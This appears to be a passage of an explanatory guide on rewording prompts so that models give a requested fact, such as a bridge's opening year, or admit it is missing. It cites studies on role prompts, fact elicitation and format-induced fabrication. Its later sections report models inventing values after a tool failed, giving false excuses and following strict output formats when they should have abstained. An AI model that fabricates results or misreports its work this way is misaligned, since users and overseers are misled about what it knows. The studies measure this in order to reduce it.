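A reply with a missing step has a gap in its reasoning but can still give a result. Wang and colleagues also used a second prompt to extract each answer, so replies that stopped at a plan could have gone unnoticed. They found a plan in 90 of 100 replies to the shorter version but don't report how many of those carried out the plan.

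Some of the gain may come from choosing the best wording after seeing the scores. On AQuA, three wordings of PS+ scored between 42.9% and 46.0%, and the main results use the highest-scoring one. Extra instructions can also lower scores. A prompt that told the model to list the variables and then solve the problem step by step scored 50.5% on GSM8K, compared with 56.4% for "Let's think step by step" alone.

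Later results are mixed. *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge* (Yu, An and Schubert, 2024) tested the shorter version on three medium-sized open models. Compared with "think step by step", it raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 74.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but lowered it from 73.2% to 71.1% on CommonsenseQA.

A plan does little to help a model recall a year, so the user can delete the request for steps from the bridge prompt. Deleting it from the toll prompt could lower accuracy if the model doesn't already reason by default. The user can instead ask for both the work and the result by writing "work out the total and show the answer".

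### Removing the role or limiting it to tone

The easiest change is to delete the sentence that assigns the historian role. Expert roles rarely make factual answers more accurate, so little should be lost. If the user wanted the role for its style, the prompt can ask for that style directly, as in "Write in the style of a local history leaflet." This removes the suggestion that the model should advise like a consultant, though nobody seems to have tested whether it stops the model from writing a procedure instead of doing the task.

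A more elaborate option is to switch the role on and off during the reply. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *PERSONA SWITCH*, built on their earlier finding that a role corrects some answers and spoils others. Their method chooses between the two prompts at every step:

1. The model receives the question and the reasoning so far, once with the role and once without. It writes one more step from each prompt, stopping at a blank line.
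2. For every token in a step, a program subtracts the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely. If these are 90% and 5%, the gap is 85 percentage points. The program then averages the gaps over the whole step.
3. The step with the larger average gap joins the reasoning, and both prompts continue from there.
4. When a chosen step ends the reply, a further prompt extracts the answer.

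The step with the larger gap is supposed to be the one the model is more confident about. The researchers tested three small open models on five sets of reasoning problems, and included a version that chose between the two steps at random.

| Average accuracy | No role | Role | Random choice | Persona Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.01% | 35.94% | 40.64% | 44.11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.47% | 57.63% | 61.52% | 65.60% |
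| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.72% | 67.55% | 71.45% | 74.54% |

Persona Switch had the best average for all three models. Choosing randomly between the two prompts also beat the prompt without a role for both Llama models, so part of the gain came from mixing them. Mixing accounted for about a third of the gain for Llama 3.1 8B.

Kim and colleagues also extracted the answers before scoring, and their method might favour procedure-only responses. If the model is uncertain about when a bridge opened, the gap will be small when it writes a year, and may be larger when it writes "Check the minutes of the highways committee." The method needs access to token probabilities and generates two steps for every one it keeps, so a person can't use it in a chat window.

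### Supplying the missing knowledge

If the model has never learned when the bridge opened, rewording the question won't help. The user can paste in a source or let the model search for one. Asking the model to list relevant facts first can help only if it has learned some.

Yu and colleagues tested this last approach. They told the model to list facts relevant to a question without answering it. Then they pasted the list and the question into a new conversation and asked for the answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on 500 questions from each set.

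| | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 73.20% | 72.07% | 84.53% |
| Direct question | 76.93% | 72.73% | 86.67% |
| Facts and answer in one conversation | 74.53% | 74.53% | 83.07% |
| Facts pasted into a new conversation | 77.67% | 76.44% | 88.33% |

Listing facts first gave the best results, but only with a new conversation. Yu and colleagues think models make better use of information when it comes from the user. On CommonsenseQA, the gain over a direct question was less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement over "think step by step" on that set came from not asking for steps.

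In the same study, Phi-3, a model with 14 billion parameters, gave no definite answer to 21 of the StrategyQA questions with "think step by step" and to 8 with the list of facts. The published example asks whether cactus fruit would be an important menu item for a restaurant inspired by Cuauhtémoc. The prompt required a yes or no, but the model weighed both sides and finished with "It depends". This shows step-by-step reasoning ending without the requested result, although the model didn't give a procedure in place of an answer.

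Facts that the model lists itself can also mislead it. When Phi-3 listed facts for the same question, it treated Cuauhtémoc, an Aztec emperor, as a place in Mexico City. It then gave a definite answer with this list in its prompt.

In *Beyond Elicitation*, Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) compared drawing out information a model already contains with giving it new information. They use "elicitation" to mean using software to search for a better wording of the prompt, not having the model list facts. Their method uses a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, to analyze a smaller model's mistakes, identify the facts it lacked and add them to the prompt. They tested two small models on 15 sets of questions about finance, law and medicine.

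| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 60.1% | 57.5% |
| Best search for a better wording | 61.5% | 58.9% |
| Web search | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| Missing facts written into the prompt | 67.6% | 64.9% |

The difference was greatest on MedConceptsQA, which asks about medical codes. Llama's accuracy rose from 28.3% to 51.7% with the added facts. One of these was that the ending "0Z" in a particular coding system means a procedure used no device. A model can't work that out by reasoning longer. One of the wording searches produced an instruction to analyse the code's suffixes, but that instruction doesn't supply their meaning.

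However, the researchers chose training questions that resembled the test questions, which probably increased the gain. An audit found that about 7.5% of the added information was inaccurate. The prompts used about 2,800 tokens per question, though the model replied in 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds with web search. More text doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues added similar questions from the training set to the prompt, average accuracy fell to 58.5% for Llama and 53.0% for Qwen.

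Neither study counted procedures. For the bridge, the user could paste in a chapter of local history or switch on web search. If the source contains the year, the model only has to find it there.

### When a demand for an answer produces a fabrication

The line reserved for the year can lead the model to make one up if the source doesn't contain it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests of GPT-5.2, describes a test that asked questions about images that had been removed and recorded whether the model still tried to answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely to make up answers than earlier models. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts had strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed them when it should have abstained.

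The same could happen with "Year:". Directions to an archive do little harm, but a made-up 1934 could end up on a plaque. Whether it is worth demanding an answer depends on how likely the model is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost *c* and a procedure be worth *v*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, demanding an answer pays when

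*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *v*, or *p* > (*c* + *v*)/(1 + *c*).

Suppose a procedure scores 0.2, a right year scores 1 and a wrong year scores −1. Giving a year then scores better on average only if the model is right more than 60% of the time. If a wrong year scores −9, the model has to be right more than 92% of the time. For some tasks, a wrong answer could do so much harm that a procedure is the better reply. Anthropic gives developers an instruction for questions about children's doses of over-the-counter medicine. Under this instruction, if Claude can't search the web, it names no dose and tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist, or to check the chart on the packaging.

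A prompt can also reduce fabrication by giving the model another way to finish. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to look up a value, such as an account balance or a stock level, with a tool that always returned something unusable. A reply counted as dishonest if it asserted a value the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false excuse, such as not being able to access account balances.

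The rate of dishonest replies was 10.17% with a neutral prompt, 14.10% with one that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, and 24.67% with the standard prompt from CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Almost all of the dishonest replies asserted a value, and false excuses never exceeded 2%. With the prompt to use the tool's value, the model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its replies were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blanked out.

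Sethi and colleagues then tried three changes to this prompt on the same 688 questions.

| Change | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Add an instruction to check the tool's result | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check its result | 4.51% |
| Add a status line that names failure as an option | 0.87% |

The status line had to come before the answer and read either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The prompt told the model to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value, and listed examples such as an empty result or unreadable text. With this addition, 92 replies became honest and one became dishonest. The researchers argue that an instruction to check the result isn't enough because the model still has no permitted alternative to answering. The list of examples may have helped too, since the other two changes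 didn't include it.

The addition was less effective in the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, where it reduced the rate by a factor of two to five. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

The tool never worked in these tests, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. We don't know how often the status line would make a model report a failure when it had the right value. Users could lose good answers to these false reports, which is the problem the other repairs are meant to solve.

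### A prompt with two permitted endings

The last version of the bridge prompt combines these repairs. It asks directly for the year, leaves out the role and the request for steps, and allows the model to finish without a year if it gives a reason:

> In what year did Tarnbeck Bridge open? Use the extract below and anything you reliably know about the bridge. Write in the style of a local history leaflet.
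>
> Finish with one line in one of these forms:
>
> Year: the year it opened
>
> No year: what is missing, and where I could find it
>
> Use the second form if neither the extract nor your own knowledge gives the year.

The second form still lets the model direct the user to an archive, but the response must also state that the year is missing instead of only describing how to find it. A user who would accept a decade should add a third form for that. Without it, the model may guess an exact year or give none.

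This prompt is untested. A test should include extracts that give the year, to see how often the model writes "No year" instead of the correct answer. It should also check the reasons the model gives, because Sethi and colleagues saw replies that correctly reported a failure but gave a false explanation for it.
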